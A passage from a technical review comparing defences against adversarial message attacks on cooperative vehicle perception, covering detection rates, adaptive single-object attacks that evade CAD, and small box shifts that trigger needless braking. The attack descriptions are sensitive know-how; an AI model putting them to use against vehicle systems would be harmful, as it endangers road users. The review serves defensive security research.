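| GLST, two Pretend Benign attackers | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 83% |

The similar percentages do not mean that the defences are equally good, because the detectors, attacks and scenes differ. The percentages also need to be compared with a control, a vehicle that ignores every message and is therefore immune to this kind of attack. In the PRBI experiments such a vehicle had an AP of 0.56, so ignoring every message would have recovered 64 per cent of the loss. With 0.56 as the baseline, PRBI preserved 55 per cent of the benefit of collaborating. The results for CP-Guard+ and GLST cannot be corrected in this way because they do not include a vehicle working alone.

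Two of the papers' claims need correcting. The abstract of *All Vehicles Can Lie* states that PRBI restores precision to between 79.4 and 86.9 per cent of its level before the attack. Those figures are the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered, averaged over two overlap thresholds. Hu and colleagues write that CP-Guard+ consistently outperforms MADE and ROBOSAC, but when they raised the limit on alterations to 0.5, MADE and ROBOSAC did better against one of the three attacks, with AP values of 0.65 and 0.62 compared with 0.61 for CP-Guard+.

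### Attacks on a single object

Most of these tests used attacks that damage the whole scene and are therefore easy to notice. He and colleagues counted an average of 0.87 false objects per frame without an attack, about 30 with one standard gradient method, and 321 with another. Pretend Benign produced fewer than three with a single attacker.

Defences do much worse against narrower attacks. Tao and colleagues tested ROBOSAC, GCP and CP-Guard, the predecessor of CP-Guard+. All three stopped every attack that damaged the whole scene, but they stopped only 12 to 18 per cent of previously published attacks that added one false object. Those attacks lowered AP by only about two points, so they would hardly show in a table of recovered AP.

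CAD, which compares occupancy maps, stopped 83.5 per cent of the single false objects. Tao and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker uses the vehicles' shared views to choose where and when to act. CAD's success rate fell to 32.0 per cent, a relative drop reported as "62%" in the abstract, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 9.1 per cent. The attacker gained much less when hiding real objects, and CAD still stopped 78 per cent of those attacks. This is probably because a hidden object often remains visible to another vehicle, while a false object can be placed where no other vehicle can see.

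Zhang and colleagues studied whether small errors can cause unsafe driving. Their attack keeps every object on the list but shifts one car slightly in each frame. Shifting a two-metre-wide car half a metre sideways gives its box an IoU of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 with the true box, so a comparison of objects with the usual threshold of 0.5 accepts it. Tracking software may register a series of such shifts as a lane change. In simulated driving, vehicles braked unnecessarily in 75 per cent of the scenarios in which the attack moved a car towards their lane. Five existing defences, including LUCIA, MADE and CAD, detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks.

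This undermines the argument that an attack can be ignored if it is too small to change the list of detected objects. The researchers also propose a defence that examines the feature map separately around each object that could affect the vehicle's driving. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If that rate applied to every frame at ten frames per second, there would be a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the vehicle could not brake or stop cooperating with a partner vehicle each time.

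These figures do not cover CP-Guard+, PRBI or GLST. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who optimise their messages to evade the classifier. The 97 per cent detection rate therefore applies only to five known kinds of alteration.

### Who sent it, where it acts and why it works

PRBI offers the best evidence of who sent a bad message, because it runs the detector with and without particular vehicles. If the detector finds the missing objects again when a vehicle's map is left out, that map contributed to the failure. A large distance or a classifier's output shows only that a message looks unusual. For example, CP-Guard+ flagged some messages with random noise that had not been optimised to deceive the detector.

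Residual maps can show where a message acts, but the defences discard most of this information. CP-Guard+ reduces the residual to a yes-or-no answer, and GLST to a weight for the whole vehicle. A shared-view map shows where nobody could contradict a false message, which helps in judging risk but does not show that anyone has sent one.

None of the summaries fully explains why the detector accepts the message. For Where2comm, He and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The fusion step gives more weight to regions that appear informative, so an altered region that looks informative can outweigh unaltered data. They derive this from the system's design and do not report the weights that altered regions received.

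A simulation could test the explanation, since the researcher has both the original and the altered version of each message. The researcher would fuse the altered map using the weights computed for the original. If the missing object returned, the change in weights would be necessary for the failure; if not, the altered values would be enough to cause it without any extra weight. Restoring the original values one region at a time would then show which part of the message is responsible, as swapping feature maps does inside a single detector.

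### Honest disagreement

Vehicles' detections also differ when no message is adversarial. One vehicle may detect a pedestrian whom a van hides from the others, or one vehicle's lidar may reach only the back of a car while another's reaches only the side. Tao and colleagues attribute their attack's success to regions where such differences are normal, so that a false object resembles an ordinary difference in viewpoint.

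Delay has a similar effect. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, three times the half-metre shift in the example above. Receivers can partly correct for this by predicting where objects have moved. A vehicle's position errors also displace the objects it reports. If it misjudges its heading by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from its true place. A defence strict enough to catch a false shift of half a metre may therefore reject many honest messages. The published tests of CP-Guard+ and GLST include neither delay nor position error, so their results may be too optimistic for real traffic.

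Each defence also depends on an assumption. The distance methods require honest maps to resemble one another more than altered ones do, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of attackers grows. CP-Guard+ checks each message separately and does not need an honest majority, but it relies on the receiver's own sensors. GLST relies on them too, and with more than three vehicles its global and local scores both depend on the group as well. PRBI worked with four attackers among five vehicles because it does not count votes, but it assumes that the first frame is clean. If an attack is already under way when the vehicles meet, the false scene becomes the reference, and an honest group may fail the comparison.

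A majority vote cannot help when only one vehicle can see a location. If that vehicle reports a pedestrian behind a van, the receiver cannot use a residual or a comparison of objects to determine whether the report is true or invented. The receiver can slow down as a precaution until it or another vehicle has a clear view of the spot.
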